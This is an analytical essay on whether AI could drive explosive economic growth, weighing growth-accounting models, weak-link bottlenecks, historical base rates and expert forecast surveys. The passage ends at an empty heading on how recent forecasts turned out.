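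Brown attributes the upward revision of the third-quarter figure partly to investment in AI and software. Such investment adds less to GDP than the amount spent, because some of the money goes on imports, which are part of other countries' GDP. Furman, a Harvard economist, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, which exceeds the earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About three quarters of that extra spending goes on imports.

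Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, the buildout had raised the level of GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Because the buildout took off in mid-2024, that 0.3% amounts to only about 0.15 percentage points of growth a year. The estimate counts only spending, not any productivity gains from AI, for which Furman sees only small and debatable signs.

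Other estimates are higher because they measure something different. Carpinelli and colleagues found that investment in technology, after subtracting imports, accounted for about a fifth of American growth in the first nine months of 2025. They added up all spending in that category, including ordinary software and computers. Furman also accounted for the other investment that the boom displaced by raising interest rates. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

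Carollo and colleagues, who work at the Federal Reserve, conclude that AI has had little effect on productivity so far and that the recent pickup mostly predates it. CSIS, an American think tank, is more sceptical. It cites a measure of total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, that grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. The gap between that figure and the 2.5% growth in output per hour is weaker evidence against an AI effect than it appears, because output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment, and companies were buying a lot of it.

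### What companies' investment implies

Current GDP is of little use in predicting growth in 2030, so Wachter and Wachter looked instead at how much companies are investing in the expectation of that growth. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. Their total for 2024 to 2027, based on both actual figures and forecasts, is $2,452 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimated how much more productive AI would have to become for that investment to break even.

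Equipment is assumed to lose a quarter of its value each year, so investment of $155 billion would just maintain a stock of $620 billion. In the model, the stock that companies want rises in proportion to productivity. They must buy enough to reach the new level in the first year and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three:

productivity factor = (2,452/620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

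The companies are therefore investing as if the AI sector's productivity had risen 2.7-fold. Because the sector began at only about 3% of the economy, this adds just 5.4% to GDP by 2030. The larger results come from allowing a further boom of the same size in 2029 and another in 2030, each with a probability of 50%:

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | GDP added by 2030 | AI's share of output |
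|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

Only the first row follows from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose a 50% probability of a boom because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the paper is weak evidence for growth of 20% or 58%. They acknowledge that the companies may be wrong, as telecoms firms were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, or may be overbuilding because each hopes to win the market.

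The paper gives AI's contribution in the singularity scenario as 8.3% a year, which is 58.2% divided by seven years. The compound rate is 6.8%, or 8.9% with ordinary growth included, as in the comparison table. A seven-year average does not show when the growth happens. The two further booms make GDP 50% larger than in the moderate scenario. If all of that increase comes in 2029 and 2030, the economy grows by more than 22% in each of those years, faster than the United States grew at the height of the Second World War.

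## Why past growth had a ceiling, and whether AI could raise it

Six of the thirteen forecasts and stories in the comparison require growth that no frontier or catch-up economy has achieved. Knowing what kept past economies from growing faster helps us judge whether AI could produce that growth.

### Where Singapore's growth came from

Economists divide a country's growth among its sources with the growth-accounting equation:

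g_Y = g_A + a·g_K + (1 − a)·g_L

Output grows at the rate g_Y, capital (machines, buildings and other equipment) at g_K and labour at g_L. The weight a is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The remaining term, g_A, is growth in total factor productivity. Economists calculate it as the output growth that capital and labour do not explain, and treat it as a rough measure of technology.

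The economist Alwyn Young applied the equation to East Asia in *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995). Singapore's output grew by 8.7% a year from 1966 to 1990, its capital by 11.5% and its labour by 5.7%, counting a better-educated worker as more labour. Capital earned about 49% of income, so:

8.7% ≈ 0.2% + 0.49 × 11.5% + 0.51 × 5.7%

Capital accounts for 5.6 percentage points of the growth, labour for 2.9 and technology for almost nothing. Chang-Tai Hsieh later disputed the technology figure. Using wages and returns on capital instead of the national accounts, he found that productivity had grown more than two percentage points a year faster than Young had estimated. Even by his estimate, most of the growth came from capital and labour.

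Growth from putting more people to work has a limit. In an essay on Alwyn Young's results, Paul Krugman pointed out that the employed share of Singapore's population rose from 27% to 51%. That rise alone added about 2.7% a year to the workforce, but the share could not double again because more than half the population was already employed.

Capital has diminishing returns. If a country invests 40% of its output each year and loses 5% of its capital to wear, its capital grows 15% a year when it is worth two years of output. Once capital is worth four years of output, the same investment rate makes it grow only 5% a year. The ratio of capital to output rises whenever capital grows faster than output, as it did in Singapore.

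Technology can improve quickly while a country is copying richer ones, but only until it catches up. After that, capital and output tend to grow at the same rate, and the equation reduces to g_Y = g_L + g_A/(1 − a). If labour grows by 0.5% a year, productivity grows by 1%, and capital earns 40% of income, output grows by 2.2%, which is close to the usual American rate. For output to grow by 15% a year with the same labour growth, productivity would have to grow by 8.7% a year.

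### Labour that investment can buy

An AI system that can do a worker's job changes the labour term, because companies can build more such systems just as they build more machines. Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital has always been accumulable. Labour once was too, according to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

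Before modern times, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to reach 3%. This feedback loop broke down around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose. Growth per person in the leading economies has stayed near 2% a year since about 1900. If AI can replace workers in both production and research, extra output can pay for more AI to do this work, and growth should accelerate again, as it did before 1880.

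Growth accelerates in this account because many people can use an idea at once. Doubling the number of factories and workers doubles output, and output more than doubles if the larger workforce also finds better methods. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

The historical evidence for the loop is suggestive but thin. Davidson cites a comparison of five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years. Their technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BC. The chance of a random match is only 1 in 120, but the regions ranged from Eurasia to Flinders Island, off Tasmania, and differed in far more than population. Estimates of ancient output are also very uncertain. One model fitted to them gives a median date of 2043 for the start of explosive growth, but models of this kind typically imply that the world should already be growing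 at about 7% a year. When Davidson tied the trend to recent growth, the predicted date moved back by about 40 years, to the 2080s.

Davidson found that many growth models produce explosive growth if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour rises above 1, which means that enough capital can completely replace any worker. He puts the probability that AI that can replace workers in this way arrives in time at more than 30%, and the probability that explosive growth follows if it does at more than one third. Together, these imply a probability of more than 10% that explosive growth occurs this century. That figure is a lower bound, and Davidson's own estimate, given in an appendix, is about 30%.

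Economists in the survey that Davidson consulted were far more sceptical. Each thought it at least 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. But the survey did not mention AI and showed them only 20th-century growth rates, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would expect if AI could do every job.

### Thresholds for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) makes three arguments, each with a numerical threshold. The first concerns the feedback loop between research and output. American data suggest that ideas become harder to find, so that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about a quarter. Growth would still accelerate if doubling capital and AI labour raised output at least 1.6-fold. This threshold is easy to pass, since a second set of identical factories and workers should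 roughly double output.

The loop alone would raise growth slowly, however. In their equation for such an economy, the growth rate also rises by about a quarter each time output doubles. An economy that started at 3% a year would need about 94 years to reach 30%. Explosive growth within a decade or two therefore requires something to raise growth sharply at the start.

The second argument provides that, without any new technology after the AI itself. If labour and capital can both grow through investment, neither holds the other back, and growth does not fade. Its speed depends on the share of output that the economy saves, s, and the cost of building one AI worker, c. Growth is more than 30% a year if:

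c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The estimate of c assumes that AI could match the efficiency of the human brain, which may perform the equivalent of 10^15 calculations per second. At 2023 prices, this much computing cost about $15,000. On these figures, an economy would have to save 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate for Western countries.

Growth in this model is proportional to c^(−0.7), so the result is sensitive to c. If the brain performs ten times as many calculations, which is at the high end of the estimates, growth falls from 30% to 6% a year. With the original number of calculations, but a $100,000 robot for each AI worker, it falls to about 7%. But computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would offset a tenfold increase in calculations in a little over eight years.

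The formula also leaves out depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if AI workers and other capital lost 30% of their value each year, the economy would have to save 40% of its output. If it saved 20%, it would just replace what it lost and would not grow.

A less visible assumption is that the economy could run on far less ordinary capital, such as factories and power stations. The economy in the model grows fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers, which leaves 6% of output for ordinary capital. That 6% can add 30% a year to the capital stock only if the stock is worth a fifth of a year's output. Erdil and Besiroglu put the American capital stock at $70 trillion, or about two and a half times output in 2023, so each dollar of output would need only about a twelfth as much ordinary capital as it does now. That might be possible for software, but it is hard to imagine for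 steel or housing.

The third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years could raise output enough to push growth above 30% for a while, even if growth later returned to normal. This argument uses almost the same formula as the case for bottlenecks.

### The GATE model

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) combines these mechanisms in a simulation of the world economy. Investment in chips and AI research increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Developers can then train models that perform a larger share of tasks, and run more copies of them as "digital workers". Output is:

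Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

T combines all the labour tasks, whether people or AI perform them. K is capital, and F is a fixed input such as land. A is total factor productivity, which the model holds constant, so AI raises output only by adding labour and encouraging investment. The model leaves out any effect of AI on research outside chips and AI itself, so its growth rates are lower than they might otherwise be.

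Building quickly costs extra. In GATE, adding an amount I to a capital stock K costs I + a_K·I²/(2K), where a_K is roughly the number of years an economy needs to double its capital without serious difficulty. If a_K is two years, adding 10% to the stock in one year costs 10% more than the normal price, and doubling it in one year costs twice as much as normal. GATE lets users change a_K because nobody knows how fast a world economy full of AI workers could build.

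Other settings push growth up. An all-knowing planner chooses every investment to maximise people's long-run consumption, and by default, workers whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks at once. Cunningham gives the planner's ideal AI investment for 2025 as about $25 trillion, or a fifth of world output. That is about 30 times Furman's estimate of yearly spending on American data centres in 2026. GATE's growth of 30% a year by 2035 therefore describes what might be possible if the world invested in AI on that scale, not what companies and investors are likely to do. Optional settings for uncertainty about AI and for companies that cannot capture all the benefits of their research reduce investment.

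### Weak links

The main argument against explosive growth is that an economy needs many tasks, and the ones AI cannot do will hold back the rest. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As automated goods become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and activities whose productivity barely improves become a larger part of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Automation can therefore continue for a very long time without speeding up growth, as happened through the 20th century. But their model allows explosive growth if AI fully automates both production and research.

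Charles Jones has since developed the idea under the name "weak links". One example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Jones also notes, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. As Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth would accelerate only after AI had taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

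The strength of a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper than the others, the economy uses only about 5% more of it relative to them. Suppose that AI makes free all the tasks that account for a share s of costs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show that output is then multiplied by:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

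With σ at 0.5 and s at one half, output doubles. Doing more of the free tasks cannot raise it further, because the economy still needs the other half. If the doubling takes ten years, growth from this source is 7.2% a year for that decade and then stops.

This assumes that nobody changes jobs. If the workers and machines that AI displaces can all move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get twice the resources and output doubles again, for a fourfold rise overall, or 14.9% a year over ten years. The exponent becomes 1/(1−σ), the version Erdil and Besiroglu use. The table gives the growth factor for other cases, with the yearly rate over ten years in brackets.

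| Elasticity | Half of costs free, nobody moves | Half free, everyone moves | 90% free, nobody moves | 90% free, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 (3%) | 2.7 (10%) | 2.7 (10%) | 27 (39%) |
| 0.5 | 2 (7%) | 4 (15%) | 10 (26%) | 100 (58%) |
| 0.75 | 8 (23%) | 16 (32%) | 1,000 (100%) | 10,000 (151%) |

The same formula can therefore support either side. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and assume that AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. Output then rises by only 18%, or by 78% if all the displaced resources move to other tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu use an elasticity of 0.5, leave 10% of tasks to people, and get a 100-fold rise in output.

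The larger numbers in the table overstate what AI could do soon, because no task becomes completely free. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI supplied only nine times as much of each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the number of employed people in the United States.

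### Simulating the weak links

Jones and Tonetti also simulated how quickly the weak links would disappear. They estimated that since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most growth came from moving tasks from people to machines. If automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of American productivity growth since then would not have happened.

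In the first simulation, AI continues this historical pattern. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% in 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the second, machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches almost 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless there are tasks that only people can ever do. Infinite income is impossible in reality, but in the model it means that growth keeps accelerating. So even a model built around bottlenecks can produce explosive growth within a few decades.

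Neither simulation is a precise forecast. The faster one starts with growth of 4.2% and exceeds 6% by 2030, but actual American growth in 2026 was well below 4%. The historical estimates rely on ChatGPT's answers about which of roughly 150 tasks in each industry machines had taken over by each year, a step that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The results have also changed between drafts. The February abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), has output 19% higher by 2060, while the March version has income per person 13% higher.

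### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower figure by considering only what AI is likely to do within ten years. He estimates that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the American economy and that companies would find it profitable to use for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each of these tasks, and labour is a little over half of the total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by these two figures gives a 0.71% gain in total factor productivity over the decade. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. Adjusting for harder tasks brings the gain below 0.53%.

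The multiplication is hard to dispute, but two of the inputs are out of date. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which compared the cost of building a separate system for each task with workers' wages. A general-purpose model can do many tasks without being rebuilt for each. The 27% comes from experiments in which AI assisted workers, whereas the agents that companies were buying in 2026 can complete whole tasks themselves. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same method with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times as much.

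Acemoglu's estimate does not contradict the case for explosive growth, because the two concern different technologies. Acemoglu assumes that AI changes one task in twenty, while Davidson and GATE examine what happens if it can eventually do all of them. A scenario in which AI replaces most workers by 2028 assumes far more automation than Acemoglu does, so it would be circular to use his estimate as evidence against the growth that follows.

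### How each side replies

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, debated these questions with Besiroglu in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023. Clancy doubted that more intelligence alone would speed up research, because new knowledge often depends on physical experiments, and people and institutions take time to adopt new methods. For example, a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, however quickly AI designs the drug. Besiroglu thought that an enormous AI workforce could find ways around many of these obstacles, and that the potential profits would give companies and governments a strong incentive to remove others.

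Erdil and Besiroglu's paper considers nine objections to explosive growth from AI. They judged it unlikely that regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, unreliable AI or errors in GDP statistics would block such growth. They thought the other four objections very unlikely to be decisive: that research gets harder, that people prefer human-made services, that growth faces physical limits, and that earlier technologies did not accelerate growth. If each objection had an independent 10% chance of being decisive, there would be a 61% chance that at least one was. They argue that the true figure is lower because the objections are related. An AI workforce good enough to overcome one bottleneck would probably be good at overcoming others. They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and think a probability below 20%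 would be unreasonably low.

They argue that scarce inputs leave plenty of room for growth. People use about 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth, and towns and cities cover only about 1.5% of its habitable land. These figures show how large the economy could eventually become, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly anyone could build the solar farms.

The 2026 replies to Jones and Tonetti are mostly about how soon AI will automate the remaining tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to economists' belief that weak links are serious constraints. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. The comparable figure is 13% in what appears to be a later version of their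 fastest scenario.

### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the dispute comes down to three quantities that economists can measure, at least roughly.

The share of tasks that AI has automated is the easiest measure to track. AI was involved in about 1.4% of all work by 2026, according to the estimate behind the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. Slow growth this early fits either side's view, because automating the last tasks raises output the most. With an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who move freely between tasks, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by 23%, while going from 80% automated to 90% raises it fourfold. Erdil and Besiroglu think the whole process could take 30 to 40 years at the slowest. If AI does a large and rising share of work for a decade and growth barely changes, that would be strong evidence that weak links limit growth.

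The elasticity of substitution is harder to measure. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates for capital and labour in the American economy, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti note that the elasticity between tasks is different, because companies can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks. This makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves, so the elasticity between tasks may be lower.

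Spending data can also help estimate the elasticity between tasks. If the elasticity is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their money on a task as it becomes cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold fall in price cuts spending on the task, relative to other tasks, by about two thirds. Spending on AI has soared as AI prices have fallen, but this is weak evidence of a high elasticity between tasks. Much of that spending comes from AI taking over tasks that people used to do, and both sides already assume that AI can replace workers within a task. A better test would be whether total spending on a task that AI has already taken over, such as routine translation, rises or falls as the task gets cheaper.

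The third quantity is how fast the economy can expand its stock of physical capital. Erdil and Besiroglu think that capital bottlenecks would not prevent explosive growth if the world could expand this stock by 30% a year. They point out that this is only double the roughly 15% that China's economy has grown in a single year. But Singapore's capital grew by 11.5% a year over 24 years, even though it could buy machines from abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do.

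Explosive growth could still be possible if capital grew more slowly than output. With their weights of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital, output can grow by 30% a year while capital grows by only 10%, as long as the AI workforce grows by 39%. After ten years, each worker would have about a tenth as much equipment as at the start. Whether such an economy could keep growing depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for machines and buildings. The speed of construction therefore matters most if it is a poor substitute.

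Nvidia's sales rose eightfold in three years, which gives AI chips a precedent for fast growth that other capital, such as factories, mines and power stations, lacks. At Singapore's rate, a capital stock doubles in 6.4 years, whereas the robot economy in *AI 2027* doubles in about one year.

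## How much a lack of precedent should count against a story

Someone who objects that no large economy has ever grown by 30% a year might mean that such growth is impossible, that it is improbable, or that a story containing it needs an explanation. Each claim requires different evidence.

Past growth cannot show that a higher rate is impossible. In 1700, world growth of 3% a year had no precedent, but it has happened since. Showing that a rate is impossible requires identifying a limit that rules it out. For example, AI revenue cannot triple every year forever because customers have limited money to spend, but that limit does not rule out tripling next year.

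A curve that fits past growth well can still fail as a forecast if growth runs into limits. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. David Roodman, who retells this in a 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, thinks they meant the date as a joke. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

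The demand for an explanation is easier to defend. When a figure far exceeds the record and nobody can say why, the figure is often misleading. Enron's revenue and Ireland's growth of 25% in 2015 both came largely from accounting. Moderna's 23-fold growth, by contrast, had an obvious cause, because governments had ordered the vaccine in advance. Asking for a cause therefore helps separate real records from false ones without requiring a view on how likely the growth was.

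### What zero cases out of 60 can show

Statistics can limit how probable an unprecedented outcome is. Suppose that none of 60 comparable past cases reached some growth rate. If the true frequency of such growth is p, the chance of finding no examples among 60 independent cases is (1 − p)^60. That chance is 5% when p is 4.9%, and smaller when p is higher. The 95% upper bound on the frequency is therefore about 3/60, or 5%, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

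The bound is the highest frequency that fits the data reasonably well, and the best estimate is lower. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate the frequency, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1/62, or 1.6%.

With fewer cases, the bound is too loose to be much use. The 80 years from 1946 to 2025 contain only 16 separate five-year periods of American growth. None of them averaged as much as 6% a year, but the upper bound on the frequency of 15% growth is still 17%. Few people would put the chance that high, because all 16 periods fell far short of 15%. The bound doesn't reflect the size of that shortfall, because it is based only on whether each period reached 15%.

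If the next five-year period is like the previous 16, it has a 1 in 17 chance, or about 6%, of being the fastest of them all. Growth of 15% would be about 2.5 times the record of 5.9%, and estimating its chance requires an assumption about how quickly the chance falls as the growth rate rises. If the chance of exceeding a rate falls with the square of the rate, the chance of reaching 15% is 0.9%, compared with 0.14% if it falls with the fourth power. Sixteen periods are far too few to tell which assumption is closer to the truth.

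This applies only if the new case belongs to the same class as the old ones. Company growth tables that ended in 2015 were a poor guide to Moderna because they contained nothing like a new vaccine in a worldwide emergency. An economy in which AI can do most jobs might differ just as much from past economies. But anyone can dismiss any historical record by calling the new case special. Choosing the class before calculating the result helps guard against this, as does reporting the bound for both a wide class and a narrow one.

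### Growth has accelerated before

For the class of all human history, faster growth than ever before is not unheard of. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, put the feedback loop between population and ideas into a formula. If technology grows at a rate proportional to population, and population grows in step with technology, then:

growth rate of population = g × p / (1 − a)

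Here p is population, g is how productive each person is at research, and a measures how strongly output responds to extra workers on a fixed amount of land. If population doubles, its growth rate doubles too.

The formula fits the period from 1800 to 1960 closely. In Kremer's data, population rose from 900 million to 3.0 billion, a factor of 3.4, while its growth rate rose from 0.58% to 2.02% a year, a factor of 3.5. By 1980 the formula no longer fit. It implied growth of about 3% a year for a population of 4.5 billion, but the actual rate was 1.8%. A more general version of Kremer's model allows for this slowdown, because people in it have fewer children once they become rich enough.

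Roodman applied the idea to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, with this equation for the growth rate:

growth rate = s × (output)^B

Growth is exponential if B is 0, and the growth rate is proportional to output if B is 1, as in Kremer's formula for population. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46%. Any B above 0 makes output infinite at some date. Roodman's median estimate of that date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

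That date depends on how fast the world economy is growing now. Without random shocks, the equation reaches infinity in 1/(B × growth rate) years. For that to happen in 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. With actual growth of about 3%, the date is around 2080, close to what Davidson found after tying the trend to recent growth.

Roodman also added random shocks to the model and tested it against history. When he fitted it only to earlier data, output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while all four data points since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. Growth rose too suddenly in the 19th century, and has been too slow recently, to fit a smooth curve.

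Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, allowed for sudden changes by dividing history into periods of steady exponential growth:

| Mode | Doubling time | Doublings of world output it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Another change of that size would make the economy double about every one to two weeks. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson concludes more cautiously that history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

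Growth in the industrial mode has not matched Hanson's model. Hanson explained the world's doubling time of roughly 15 years in 2000 as a stage in a slow transition towards 6.3 years. But output took 19 years to double after 2000, so growth slowed when the model implied it would speed up.

Hanson's history still gives a rough base rate for a change of growth mode, but the rate depends on how one measures time. Two changes in the roughly 7,000 years since farming took over is about 0.3% per decade. Two changes in about 26 doublings of world output is about 8% per doubling, or about 4% per decade with output doubling every 20 years or so. The two rates per decade differ by more than a factor of ten, and both are based on only two events.

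### Objections to the long trend

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little support for a long-standing trend of this kind. Much of the ancient data is close to guesswork. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that could have been a single change with no long trend behind it.

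Agreement between databases is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the sources of two of the main series. Brad De Long built his estimates of ancient output from Kremer's population figures, and Kremer had used a 1978 population atlas by McEvedy and Jones. Angus Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas for the years before 1500.

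A modest error in one ancient population figure would turn part of the acceleration into a slowdown. In Kremer's figures, population grows by about 0.04% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.06% a year from then until 1500. If the population in AD 1 was 255 million, 50% higher than Kremer's 170 million, the first rate is still about 0.04%, but the second falls to 0.03%.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted in the comments on Garfinkel's essay that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are unreliable. But growth also accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. A model with several separate growth modes also has more parameters to adjust, so it should fit the past more closely even if it is wrong. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any value above 0 implies accelerating growth. A history of sudden jumps does not rule out another one. Roodman nevertheless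 put significant weight on the possibility that the jumps are all in the past, and doubted that sophisticated mathematics could extract much more from such bad data. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

Recent growth is a more serious problem for the trend because the data are much better. A graph in Conversable Economist shows that American income per person has followed a line of 2% annual growth since 1870, apart from the Depression and the war years. It rose about twentyfold over that period without any lasting acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that world growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run pattern.

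Steady growth in the past does not settle what happens once the causes of growth change. Jones begins with the same 150 years of steady growth and still considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed growth up. Long-run history is a good reason not to treat 2% growth as fixed, but it is a poor guide to when growth might change or how fast it would become.

### How evidence of a mechanism changes the odds

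Bayes' rule shows how much new evidence should change a low starting probability. Let H be the hypothesis that growth becomes much faster within a decade, and E the discovery that AI does a quarter of all paid work. Then:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not H) × P(not H)]

Suppose the probability of H starts at 1%, and the chance of seeing AI do that much work is 80% if growth is about to become much faster and 10% otherwise. The numerator is 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, and the denominator is 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.99, or 0.107. The new probability is 7.5%, which is more than seven times the old one but still low.

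The inputs are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to them. This table keeps P(E given H) at 80% and varies the other two, including the two base rates from Hanson's history:

| Starting probability | E has a 2% chance without fast growth | 10% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 11% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 29% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 63% | 25% | 7.7% |

Reasonable people could therefore see the same evidence and end up anywhere from below 1% to above 60%. The choice of column affects the result as much as the choice of row. For example, someone who thinks a few tasks that AI cannot do will hold back the whole economy would use the right-hand column, because they expect AI to do a lot of work without making growth much faster.

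For evidence to change the odds of unusually fast growth much, it has to be rare in worlds where growth stays normal. Electricity and computers were impressive, and American growth stayed near 2%. Evidence that AI is impressive is therefore much weaker than evidence that it is replacing workers on a large scale.

A mechanism in a story can help explain why growth in the story is fast, but it is not evidence that the story will come true. For example, a character might report in 2028 that AI does most jobs. Readers can judge separately how likely AI is to do most jobs by then, and how likely it is to produce the stated growth if it does.

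### Doubt about AI or doubt about growth

The Forecasting Research Institute put both parts of this question to 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026 and took eight hours on average. The median forecast was that American GDP would grow about 2.5% a year to 2030, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private forecasts.

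Participants also forecast growth on the assumption of rapid AI progress. In that scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now, although companies may be slow to adopt it. The table combines the company and policy groups as AI experts:

| Group | Growth, 2025–29 | With rapid AI progress, 2025–29 | With rapid AI progress, 2045–49 |
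|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

All of these medians are below the US growth rate of 5.9% a year from 1961 to 1966. The figures for 2045–49 are the better test, because most of 2025–29 would be over before AI reached the scenario's level. Even for 2045–49, the median economist's 90th percentile was 7.0%, meaning a 10% chance of faster growth.

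On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, including 14% for rapid progress, but they doubted that AI would quickly change the economy. Their most common reason was that earlier technologies, such as electricity and the car, took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

Their growth forecast depends little on AI capability, according to a rough calculation. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0% with slow AI progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probability of each scenario gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and reducing the others in proportion, would increase expected growth only to 2.8%.

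The institute reached a similar conclusion by dividing the variance in economists' forecasts for 2030 into its sources. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within the same AI scenario, and 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. This contradicts Cunningham, who argues that forecasters disagree much more about how good AI will become than about economics.

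However, the 0.3% applies more narrowly than it seems to. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. Because they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, that disagreement changes expected growth by about 0.1 points. If they had expected rapid progress to bring growth of 20%, the same disagreement would change it by more than 2 points. Disagreement about capability therefore matters much more among people who write AI scenarios, because they expect capability to have a large effect on growth. Cunningham could be right about the wider debate even if the survey result holds for its own participants.

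The survey has other limits. The institute contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 2.5% of them are in the final sample. The survey page displayed past growth prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to it. Participants may also have interpreted the rapid scenario in different ways. And a minority expected much faster growth than the medians show. When the institute pooled the AI experts' forecasts for rapid progress, the 90th percentile reached 10% a year, the highest value its analysis allowed.

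### How recent forecasts turned out

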